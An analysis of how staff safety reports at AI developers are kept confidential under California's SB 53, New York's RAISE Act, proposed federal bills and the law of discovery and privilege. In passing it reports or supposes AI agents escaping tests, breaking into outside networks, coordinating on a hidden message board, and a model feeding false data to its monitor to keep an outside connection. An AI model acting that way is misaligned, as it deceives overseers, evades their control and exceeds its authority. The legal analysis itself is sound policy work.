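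Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the reporter accuses. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and notes that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying.

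An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. LawAI points out that someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if her employer punishes her.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* exempts reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the state's new AI office, and developers' reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The section does not mention employees' reports.

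An employee can still report a critical safety incident as a member of the public, and the exemption then covers the report. A letter about a smaller near miss, or about managers who ignore their own safety rules, would depend on New York's ordinary exemptions, which fit it poorly. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of dangers to the public even when no law is broken. A New York contractor may therefore have better protection from retaliation than one in California, but less confidentiality for the report.

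New York's law is clearer about copies. The AI office may send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and the law exempts "any report transmitted" in this way. A requester therefore cannot obtain the office's reports by asking the state's attorney general for a copy the office sent. Read literally, the phrase might also protect an employee's letter once the office forwards it, though not while the letter stays in the office's own files. But the rest of the provision concerns incident reports and risk summaries, so a court would probably limit the exemption to those.

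### Which records law governs a copy?

California's SB 53 allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require them to consider the risk to the employee who wrote the report.

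SB 53's exemption is defined by the report rather than the office that holds it, so the Governor and other state agencies should be able to rely on it even though the law has no sentence about copies like New York's. The public-records act also lets an agency share a record with another agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without giving up the exemption.

The Legislature's copy of a report is less secure from disclosure. SB 53 exempts reports from the Public Records Act, but legislators' own records fall under a separate law, the Legislative Open Records Act. One of that Act's exemptions covers records that other state laws exempt, and the Legislature could probably use it to withhold a report. No California court appears to have decided this question for an AI report.

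FOIA governs a federal agency's copy, and neither state's exemption binds the agency. FOIA's exemption for records protected by another statute covers only federal statutes, so the agency could not withhold a report on the ground that California law exempts it. It would have to rely on the federal exemptions for business information and personal privacy.

California can better protect a report it sends to the FBI or another federal law-enforcement agency by obtaining a written assurance of confidentiality. The federal exemption for confidential sources expressly includes state agencies that supply information in confidence. With that assurance, the FBI could treat the state itself as the source and, in a criminal investigation, could withhold the report's contents as well as the source's identity.

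The state laws also let a federal reporting rule replace their own if the state approves the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. Under California's version, a developer could then report only to the federal government, and the only official copy would be subject to FOIA. New York would require the developer to send its AI office a copy at the same time.

| Who holds the copy | Law that governs a public request | Does the state's AI exemption apply? |
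|---|---|---|
| California's Governor or a state agency | California Public Records Act | Yes |
| California's Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Not directly, but another exemption probably does |
| Another New York agency that received it from the AI office | New York's Freedom of Information Law | Yes, expressly |
| A federal agency | FOIA | No |
| Congress | None, because FOIA excludes it | Not needed, but members may publish the report |
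| An agency in a third state | That state's records law | No |

### How anonymous is an annual summary?

Because the public cannot read the reports, both states require yearly summaries. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents each year. The Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports, and the state's register of official reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists the first as due the same day. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and may also include anything else the AI office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

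Both states must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only California's Attorney General must also leave out information that would compromise the "confidentiality of a covered employee".

Removing names works poorly when there are so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. If a summary for that month had recorded one incident, the company that was not responsible would have known that the other was.

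Covering five companies would not hide the responsible one much better. Suppose a summary records one incident, in which a model escaped an internal test. A stranger guessing at random has a 20% chance of naming the right company, and a rival that knows it was not responsible has a 25% chance. Now suppose that a company with such an incident has an 80% chance of a visible outage that year, that any other company has a 10% chance, and that only one of the five had an outage. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others. The company with the outage is 36 times as likely to be responsible as any one of the others, since (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 36. The probability that it was responsible is 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 90%.

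With 50 companies, about five besides the one responsible would have had an outage by coincidence. Given the same clue, each of the six would then have only about a 14% probability of being responsible.

Tracing the reporter can be easier still, because her employer already knows about the incident. If the Attorney General's summary describes a covered employee's report about a model reaching a university's network, the company will recognise the incident and suspect the three people who had access to the logs. Before the company considers other evidence, such as who had argued with a manager, each of them has a one-in-three chance of being the reporter. If one of them loosened the network rule, suspicion will fall mainly on the other two.

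The Attorney General could keep an employer from recognising an employee's report by publishing only a total, or by waiting to describe reports until there were enough to combine. The public would learn less, especially in the first years, when there may be only one or two reports. But a description detailed enough to help other developers avoid the same mistake may also let the employer recognise the report.

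### Criticisms of the state laws

The exemptions leave the public largely dependent on officials to act on safety reports. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who takes a warning to the public, even when danger is imminent. If the office received an alarming report and did nothing, a journalist could not use the public-records act to obtain it, and an insider who leaked it would take a considerable risk.

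California's legislators had a reasonable argument for exempting reports of recent incidents from disclosure, because publishing one could help an attacker exploit a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed, or hinder the people responding. The argument is less convincing for old incidents, but the exemption has no end date and covers the whole report, so the office could withhold an account of a problem that the developer fixed ten years earlier. A duty to publish an edited version after the repair would preserve most of the exemption's benefit, if the editing also protected the reporter.

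Luskin objects to how few people and dangers the law covers. She says its definition of a covered employee excludes knowledgeable people such as contractors, consultants, external auditors and ordinary employees. LawAI adds that developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, and that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The general whistleblower law partly answers the objection about employees, since any employee can report a violation of SB 53 under it. It does not cover contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

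The public-records exemption for complaints to the Attorney General also covers complaints from contractors. The state could therefore keep a contractor's letter from the public, while her client would remain free under SB 53 to end her contract if it discovered that she wrote it.

The fine for retaliation is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, whereas a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. LawAI argues that the employee's own lawsuit may deter the company more, because she can seek damages and a court order. SB 53 also allows a court to award her legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

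Luskin doubts this is enough, because SB 53 does not specify back pay or other damages, and she expects companies to litigate every ambiguity. Even with generous damages, an employee could sue only after her employer had identified her.

### What Congress is considering

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Luskin says the act covers current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, and does not require them to prove that anyone broke the law.

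The bill is meant to prevent retaliation. Neither Luskin nor AIWI describes a FOIA exemption in it. AIWI's suggested amendments would stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, and would protect some disclosures to the public.

Supporters were still pressing Congress for such a law in August 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In that dispute confidentiality served the employer, and the bill's supporters mostly want to free employees to speak. Keeping employees' reports secret is a separate aim, and a law could achieve either one without the other.

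In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework, the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

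That objection is fair for violations. For incidents, however, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let any member of the public report "confidentially" to an official in the Commerce Department, and the provision does not exclude a developer's own staff. The act would count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the engineer's near miss might well qualify.

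The bill's FOIA exemption, however, would not cover her report. The exemption is in section 5 and applies to assessments by independent verification organisations, the private auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. Section 4, which covers incident reports, includes the word "confidentially" and a duty to restrict access, but no exemption. If a journalist requested her report, the department would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions to withhold it. Any state attorney general who opted in would also receive incident reports, and state records law would govern those copies.

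Even the exemption for assessments has a possible defect. It cites section 552, which is the whole of FOIA, but newer statutes must cite Exemption 3 specifically. A court might still enforce such a clear instruction from Congress, but a requester could challenge the exemption on this ground.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. If the Act displaced SB 53's reporting provisions, covered employees could lose the public-records exemption for their reports without gaining an equivalent in federal law.

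Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the most careful FOIA provisions. Introduced on July 21, 2026, as S. 5061, it would have NIST collect voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected AI incidents. An event would qualify if it materially increased the risk to life, health, property or the environment, so near misses could count.

The bill would require NIST to withhold the submitted information under Exemption 3, which the bill cites by paragraph, and under state and local disclosure laws. Sharing information would not waive any existing privilege. The bill addresses the problem of copies that SB 53 leaves open, but it does not bar the use of the reports in lawsuits.

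The protection is less suited to an individual reporter. The bill invites reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, but does not mention a company's employees acting on their own. NIST would publish a database of incidents, whose descriptions would hide the identity of "those affected" unless they agreed to be named. It is unclear whether that phrase would include an engineer who reported an incident that did not harm her. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. If the developer had not reported the incident, the consultation would reveal that someone else had.

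The two remaining bills focus on getting information to the government quickly. S. 5601, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Defense to inform the armed services committees within another seven days. The account in The Vanguard USA (2026) mentions no FOIA exemption or confidentiality clause. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The PYMNTS summary does not mention confidentiality either.

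| Federal bill | What it would collect or protect | FOIA exemption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Protects workers who report from retaliation | None in the published descriptions |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports and independent assessments | For the assessments only |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Voluntary incident reports to NIST | Yes, and from state and local laws |
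| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) | Security reports from Pentagon contractors | None in the published description |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers' reports to the Commerce Department | None in the published description |

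## Does an exemption from public-records law also stop a subpoena or a lawsuit?

Usually it does not, because an exemption is a defence only against a public-records request. In a lawsuit, the holder of a relevant document generally needs a privilege to refuse to hand it over. The exemption in California's SB 53 would let the Attorney General keep the engineer's report from a journalist, but it would not determine whether a judge could order him to give it to her employer in a lawsuit. It would also have no effect on the copy in the employer's own files.

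Federal and state courts have both distinguished public-records exemptions from privileges in litigation. In *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), the D.C. Circuit explained that information an agency may withhold under FOIA is not automatically privileged in civil litigation. California's Public Records Act expressly leaves litigants' discovery rights unchanged. In *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), a state health-planning office resisted a litigant's demand for documents by citing that act's exemption for the Governor's correspondence and a common-law privilege for officials' deliberations. The California Court of Appeal held that neither applied. The office could use only the state's privilege for official information, which required the trial judge to weigh secrecy against the litigant's need.

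A privilege that protects a record from a litigant can also protect it from a journalist's public-records request. One exemption in California's Public Records Act, quoted in a paper by the City of West Hollywood, covers records that the state's Evidence Code makes privileged.

Relevance is an easy test to meet in federal court, where a party can generally get any unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defence if the request is proportionate to the case. Judges do enforce that limit. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to let OpenAI see the discovery in a copyright case against Meta because the request was too broad for OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. But a request for every staff report about one night's test would be narrow, so the engineer's employer would struggle to argue that it was disproportionate.

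### California's two privileges for government files

If a litigant wants the Attorney General's copy of the engineer's report, the Attorney General can claim the official-information privilege in section 1040 of the California Evidence Code. The privilege covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence while on duty and that nobody has officially made public. It belongs to the agency, so the engineer cannot claim it or stop the agency from waiving it.

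The privilege is absolute if a federal or state statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise the judge must decide whether the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice", without considering the agency's own interest in winning the case. SB 53 does not forbid the release of covered employees' reports, so a judge would probably have to weigh these needs.

The result would depend on what else the litigant could get. If the university sued the engineer's employer, it could demand the company's logs and question her under oath, so it would have little need for the Attorney General's copy. It would need that copy much more if the company had lost the logs. Under section 915 of the same code, the judge can read the disputed document privately if there is no other way to decide.

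Section 1041 protects an informer's name, with the same absolute rule and the same balancing. The informer must have reported a purported violation of law, in confidence, to a law-enforcement officer or an agency that administers or enforces that law. The engineer qualifies if she tells the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, that her employer broke its published safety framework. If she reports a near miss that broke no law, she is not an informer under section 1041, and the state would have to argue that her name is official information.

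A report to the Office of Emergency Services is harder to classify. The office collects incident reports under SB 53 but does not bring enforcement cases, so a litigant could argue that it neither administers nor enforces the law she says her employer broke. The office's better reply is that it administers the law by collecting the reports.

These privileges are likely to matter in California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, because each side can demand evidence from the other in discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state repeated its appeal for information from the public when it sued. OpenAI could ask for any tips the state received. The state could claim both privileges for a tip it used only as a lead. If it wanted the judge or jury to hear the engineer's account, it would normally have to call her as a witness, which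 would reveal her identity to her employer's lawyers.

### Protective orders

Judges often order disclosure with conditions. A protective order may allow only the lawyers and their experts to see a document, forbid its use outside the case, and require the parties to redact names that are not relevant to the case. The lawyers usually negotiate the terms and the judge signs the order.

A protective order is better at keeping a company's information from competitors than at keeping an employee's identity from the company. If the Attorney General had to produce the engineer's letter to her employer's outside lawyers, the order might forbid them to show it to managers. But to test what she wrote, the lawyers would have to ask questions about the software mirror and the network rule, and those questions might reveal who wrote it.

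Protection also weakens as the case proceeds. Courts require a stronger reason to seal a document that a party files to support its arguments than to restrict one exchanged in discovery, and trials are normally public. A report kept confidential under a protective order during discovery can therefore become public if it is used as a trial exhibit.

### A privilege for honest self-criticism?

Companies have long argued that courts should protect internal safety reviews, as the Air Force protects statements to crash investigators, because people will not criticise themselves on paper if an opponent can read it. The argument began in medicine. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington refused to order a hospital to produce the minutes of staff meetings that had reviewed a patient's death unless the litigant showed exceptional circumstances. He thought care would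 improve only if doctors could discuss each other's work candidly, and that they would stop doing so if the minutes became evidence in malpractice suits.

Lawyers then tried to extend this "self-critical analysis" privilege to other industries, including shipping. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The trial judge found them privileged, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It said that if the privilege existed at all, a company would have to show that the document contained its own critical analysis, that the public had a strong interest in the free flow of such information, that discovery would reduce that flow, and that the company had expected the document to remain confidential and had kept it so.

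The court rejected the cruise line's argument because discovery was unlikely to stop routine safety reviews. Companies already have reasons to look for hazards, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. The court distinguished reviews before an accident from investigations after one, which are more likely to produce an admission of fault about the event in dispute.

The engineer's report falls between the two. She wrote it after something went wrong, but the network break-in did no damage, and the company would want to know about it whether or not a court might read the report. Her employer's best argument against disclosure is that she, unlike the company, gains little by writing down a colleague's mistake or her own. *Dowling* looked mainly at the company's incentives, so it may not answer that argument.

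The Ninth Circuit noted in 2000 that it had never recognised the privilege, and other federal judges have disagreed about whether it exists outside medicine. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Court of Appeal refused to recognise it because the Evidence Code lets only the Legislature create privileges. An AI developer facing a claim in a California state court therefore cannot rely on the privilege, even if its safety reviews were frank and confidential.

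### Two judges and the pilots' reports

Airlines had a stronger case because pilots' reports come from a formal programme that the FAA supports. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a pilot reports a mistake and a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews it, usually with a promise of lenient treatment. After crashes, passengers' families have asked for these reports to show that an airline knew about a recurring danger.

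An American Airlines flight hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. In *In re Air Crash Near Cali* (1997), a federal judge in Florida declined to apply the self-critical analysis privilege to the airline's ASAP material but recognised a new, qualified privilege for it. The Supreme Court had recognised a new privilege for psychotherapists the year before. The judge believed pilots would report less if their accounts surfaced in lawsuits, and that the loss to safety would outweigh the benefit to the families. The families could still overcome the privilege by showing sufficient need.

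In August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The airline asked a federal court in Kentucky to protect its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports from discovery. In *In re Air Crash at Lexington* (2008), the court refused and ordered the airline to release them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Calls for Stronger Protection of Volunteered Aviation Safety Information* (2008), the court reasoned that Congress had limited discovery of cockpit voice recordings and transcripts and could have done the same for ASAP reports, but had not.

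The two courts considered similar programmes and disagreed mostly about whether courts or Congress should decide. The Florida judge saw a gap in the law that courts could fill, while the Kentucky court treated Congress's silence as deliberate. Neither ruling binds other courts. A 2012 law has since given the Kentucky reading some support, because it protects several airline safety programmes from FOIA requests but does not restrict discovery.

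The foundation, an independent safety organisation, responded by asking legislators for a middle position, in which a court could order discovery of a voluntary report only if the litigant showed a particular need for it and could not otherwise get a fair trial, and then only under a protective order. It warned that nearly 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced "prosecution and reprisal". It cited no study, and a passenger's lawsuit against an airline does not directly expose a pilot to either. It also mentioned reports that American Airlines and its pilots' union were considering abandoning their 14-year-old programme, which were a better sign of trouble.

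An AI developer in federal court would cite *Cali*, and its opponent would cite *Lexington*. The opponent would point out that Congress protected cyber incident reports from discovery in 2022 but has not done the same for AI. The opponent would also have the easier argument, that the developer's programme differs from the one in *Cali*, because no AI scheme yet has a regulator and a union reviewing each report.

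### When lawyers run the inquiry

The protection companies can rely on comes from involving lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had sent managers confidential questionnaires about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that attorney–client privilege covered the answers, even those from employees who were not senior, but said the government could still question those employees about the facts.

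Attorney-client privilege can cover an internal investigation even if the company had other reasons to conduct it. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) that obtaining legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of the investigation. An investigation that a developer's own safety framework requires can therefore still be privileged, provided the lawyers are really using it to advise the company.

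A separate doctrine, work product, protects what lawyers and their agents prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker, since the other side can get factual material by showing a substantial need that it cannot meet another way. A lawyer's impressions and legal theories get much stronger protection.

The closest precedents for an AI escape are court cases about security breaches. After hackers took customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers' lawyers. The judge's reasons were that Mandiant had already been on contract for such work, that the bank would probably have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and that it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The next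 year, a judge in Washington ruled similarly against the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared its consultant's report with its own technical staff and the FBI.

A developer that wants other teams to learn from an incident therefore faces a conflict, because the more widely it circulates the lawyers' report, the more the report looks like ordinary safety work. Some companies run two inquiries, one to fix the system and another to advise the lawyers, much as the Air Force does for crashes. Clark Hill claimed to have done this, but the judge did not believe that its records showed two separate inquiries.

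None of this would protect the engineer's two pages, because she wrote them before any lawyer was involved. Forwarding them to the legal department later or copying a lawyer on the original email would not make them privileged.

A company can also lose privilege by cooperating with the government. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company had waived privilege over materials from an internal investigation by sharing them with federal authorities, even though the authorities had agreed to keep them confidential. Shareholders suing the company could therefore obtain them. If the engineer's employer gave its lawyers' interview notes to an attorney general to show good faith, it might have to give them to others who sued.

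### AI companies' internal messages in court

No published order from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an AI company can withhold a staff safety report. Existing orders come mostly from copyright cases and suggest that judges will apply the ordinary rules. In March 2025 a magistrate judge in California ordered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify for six hours in authors' litigation against OpenAI, his former employer, according to Law360. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York found that the presence of lawyers in an OpenAI chat channel about deleting datasets of pirated books did not make most of its messages privileged.

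Discovery in a lawsuit can expose a confidential complaint. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising the chief executive's conduct. He sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. Two years later, lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath. He named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the memo, as the source of screenshots in it, and the transcript became public. Although the memo was not a report about a hazard, the case shows that an author's precautions and the recipients' discretion may not protect the author or a colleague who helped.

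Outside groups that talk to staff can also receive subpoenas. In the same litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the company wanted his communications with former OpenAI employees about SB 53, and the Midas Project's founder described a nearly identical demand. Calvin called it intimidation, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied. Kwon said the company was looking for undisclosed ties to Musk or other competitors.

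A recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel such a subpoena, and a broad one aimed at a critic is a good candidate. California's constitution protects journalists from being held in contempt for refusing to name a source, but this may not help a safety nonprofit. An organisation that collects staff reports to advise companies would have to persuade a court that it was doing journalism.

### California's case against OpenAI

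The largest test so far began with the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September 2026, the California Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

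California law generally forbids state officials to disclose private business records that they obtain by investigative subpoena, except in court and in certain exchanges with other authorities. Because a statute forbidding disclosure makes the official-information privilege absolute, a staff report that the state subpoenaed from a company may be harder for outsiders to get than the same report submitted voluntarily.

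On November 16 the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that the company "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

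If the state's description is complete, OpenAI had not handed over any internal staff reports by mid-November. But this is only one side's account, and it does not explain why the company withheld documents. Redactions can cover trade secrets or privileged advice as well as embarrassing facts, and a judge has not yet reviewed the redactions.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. This allegation could make staff reports central to the case, because to prove it the state would want to see who raised concerns, how managers answered and what happened to those people afterwards. OpenAI will presumably cite its written policy, which encourages staff to raise concerns in good-faith conversation, but a policy is weak evidence of how managers behave. If OpenAI used reports it had acted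 on to show that its channels worked, it would have difficulty withholding those it had not acted on.

OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He also said OpenAI had not stonewalled, had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

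Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley, that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement might spare employees from testifying, but the state's lawyers could already have read their reports by then.

### Other attorneys general

Fifteen attorneys general besides California's wrote to OpenAI on August 3, asking it to preserve all material on "any concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). That wording closely matches what staff safety reports contain. The request also covers internal reviews of the break-in and material on every employee who knew about the subjects it lists.

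The letter warned that a court could punish the company for losing such material if a lawsuit followed. It also demanded that OpenAI protect employees from reprisals for lawful whistleblowing. That demand could somewhat reassure an employee, but the letter also helps preserve her report for lawyers to read. A company that had promised to delete reporters' names after 90 days would have to suspend the deletions for anything the letter covered.

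In June, Florida accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state could hardly prove this allegation without obtaining the warnings.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, according to Myrow. Federal law exempts from FOIA any material that companies give the commission in an investigation, whether under compulsion or voluntarily in place of compulsion. The commission can still share the material with other law enforcers and use it in its own cases.

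### Congress in 2027

Individual members of Congress can request documents but cannot compel their release. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on August 10 to ask about the July incidents and request the logs. The company replied on August 31 by pointing to its published accounts and the outside reviews. In a September 2 letter, Casar (2026) called this insufficient, complaining that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not examine events before June 26, which left out the message board that agents had begun using in May.

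Several of his unanswered questions concern things that staff would have noticed first. He asked whether someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as news reports claimed. He also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authority, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. He set a deadline of September 15, but a company does not break the law by missing a deadline in such a letter.

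Congressional committees can seek the reports by subpoena instead of a public-records request, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups have marked for oversight. Senator Ed Markey joked after the election about how many subpoenas his party would issue. No committee has yet subpoenaed staff reports, and the incoming committee leaders still disagree about who should handle AI.

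The protections described above would count for less before a congressional committee, which can publish what it receives and has no judge to issue a protective order. Congress has long maintained that it need not honour attorney–client privilege, although the Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that people who receive congressional subpoenas have traditionally kept that privilege. Companies and committees usually negotiate, and a company might persuade committee staff to accept copies with the names removed.

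Refusing the subpoena would not necessarily lead to a quick penalty. A chamber can vote to hold a company in contempt, but a criminal prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which will still be part of the Trump administration. The chamber could instead file a civil suit, but that can take years. A committee that wanted the engineer's account sooner could subpoena her to testify instead of pursuing the documents.

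## What happens when an event reported in confidence must also be reported by law?

The developer must still report the event by the legal deadline, even if it promised an employee confidentiality, and the employee's confidential message may start the reporting period. The promise can still protect her name and the document she wrote, because the state laws require an account of the event, not of how the developer learned about it.

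### Deadlines and contents

California's SB 53, in the text on Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers, large or small, to report a critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's duty begins on January 1, 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

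In both states, the deadline drops to 24 hours once a developer finds that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, and the developer must then warn the police or another suitable authority.

Both states list the same four items for a report to the AI or emergency office: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The list does not include the reporter's name or how the company found out. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, so it can file before it knows the cause.

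An employee who files directly with the state, as a member of the public, gives the same four items. The laws do not require her to sign, although a state's form could ask for contact details. If her employer files, it can usually write the short statement from its logs without mentioning her, but neither state's reporting section forbids it to name her in the notice.

### When does a company "discover" what one employee knows?

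SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when the people responsible for reporting have examined the evidence. The state could reply that ordinary agency law generally treats a company as knowing whatever its employees learn about matters within their jobs. The engineer's job is to run evaluations, so the law would probably treat her employer as knowing about a model's escape as soon as she did. The state's argument is weaker for a payroll technician who saw the same logs by chance, but only until he reports them to someone whose job is to handle such incidents.

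Other laws specify what starts the reporting clock. Under the federal rule on breaches of medical records, a hospital counts as having discovered a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, even if it came from a single doctor. New York's AI law is closer to these rules than California's is, because learning the facts is enough to start its 72-hour deadline.

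A confidential channel makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways the company detects safety incidents. Its response teams investigate, and the company analyses whether the law requires a report. That order is sensible, but the deadline may run from the employee's message rather than the end of the analysis. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI promises to involve only people with "a legitimate need to know". That would include the staff who prepare a legal filing, so the company could file on time without breaking its promise.

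The date from which a reporting deadline is counted can matter a great deal. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May 2026, but the company did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. If the message board activity had been a reportable incident, California's deadline would have fallen in the first half of June if counted from when the team knew, or on August 4 if counted from July 20.

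Starting the legal reporting deadline when an employee reports an event, rather than when executives reach a decision about it, keeps a company from gaining by letting confidential reports wait. But some deadlines will then pass while managers are still working out whether the employee is right.

### One event, several deadlines

Suppose a developer is subject to both laws. On the night of Monday, March 1, 2027, a model in an ordinary training run feeds false data to the program that monitors it, and so keeps a connection to outside machines. Deceiving the developer's monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and in this example it does. An engineer reports this in a confidential message at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The safety team confirms her account from the logs at 3 p.m. on Thursday. A committee formally decides at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9, that the event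 qualifies as a critical safety incident.

| If time starts with | California deadline (15 days) | New York deadline (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's message, March 2, 9 a.m. | March 17 | March 5, 9 a.m. |
| Confirmation from the logs, March 4, 3 p.m. | March 19 | March 7, 3 p.m. |
| The committee's decision, March 9, 10 a.m. | March 24 | March 12, 10 a.m. |

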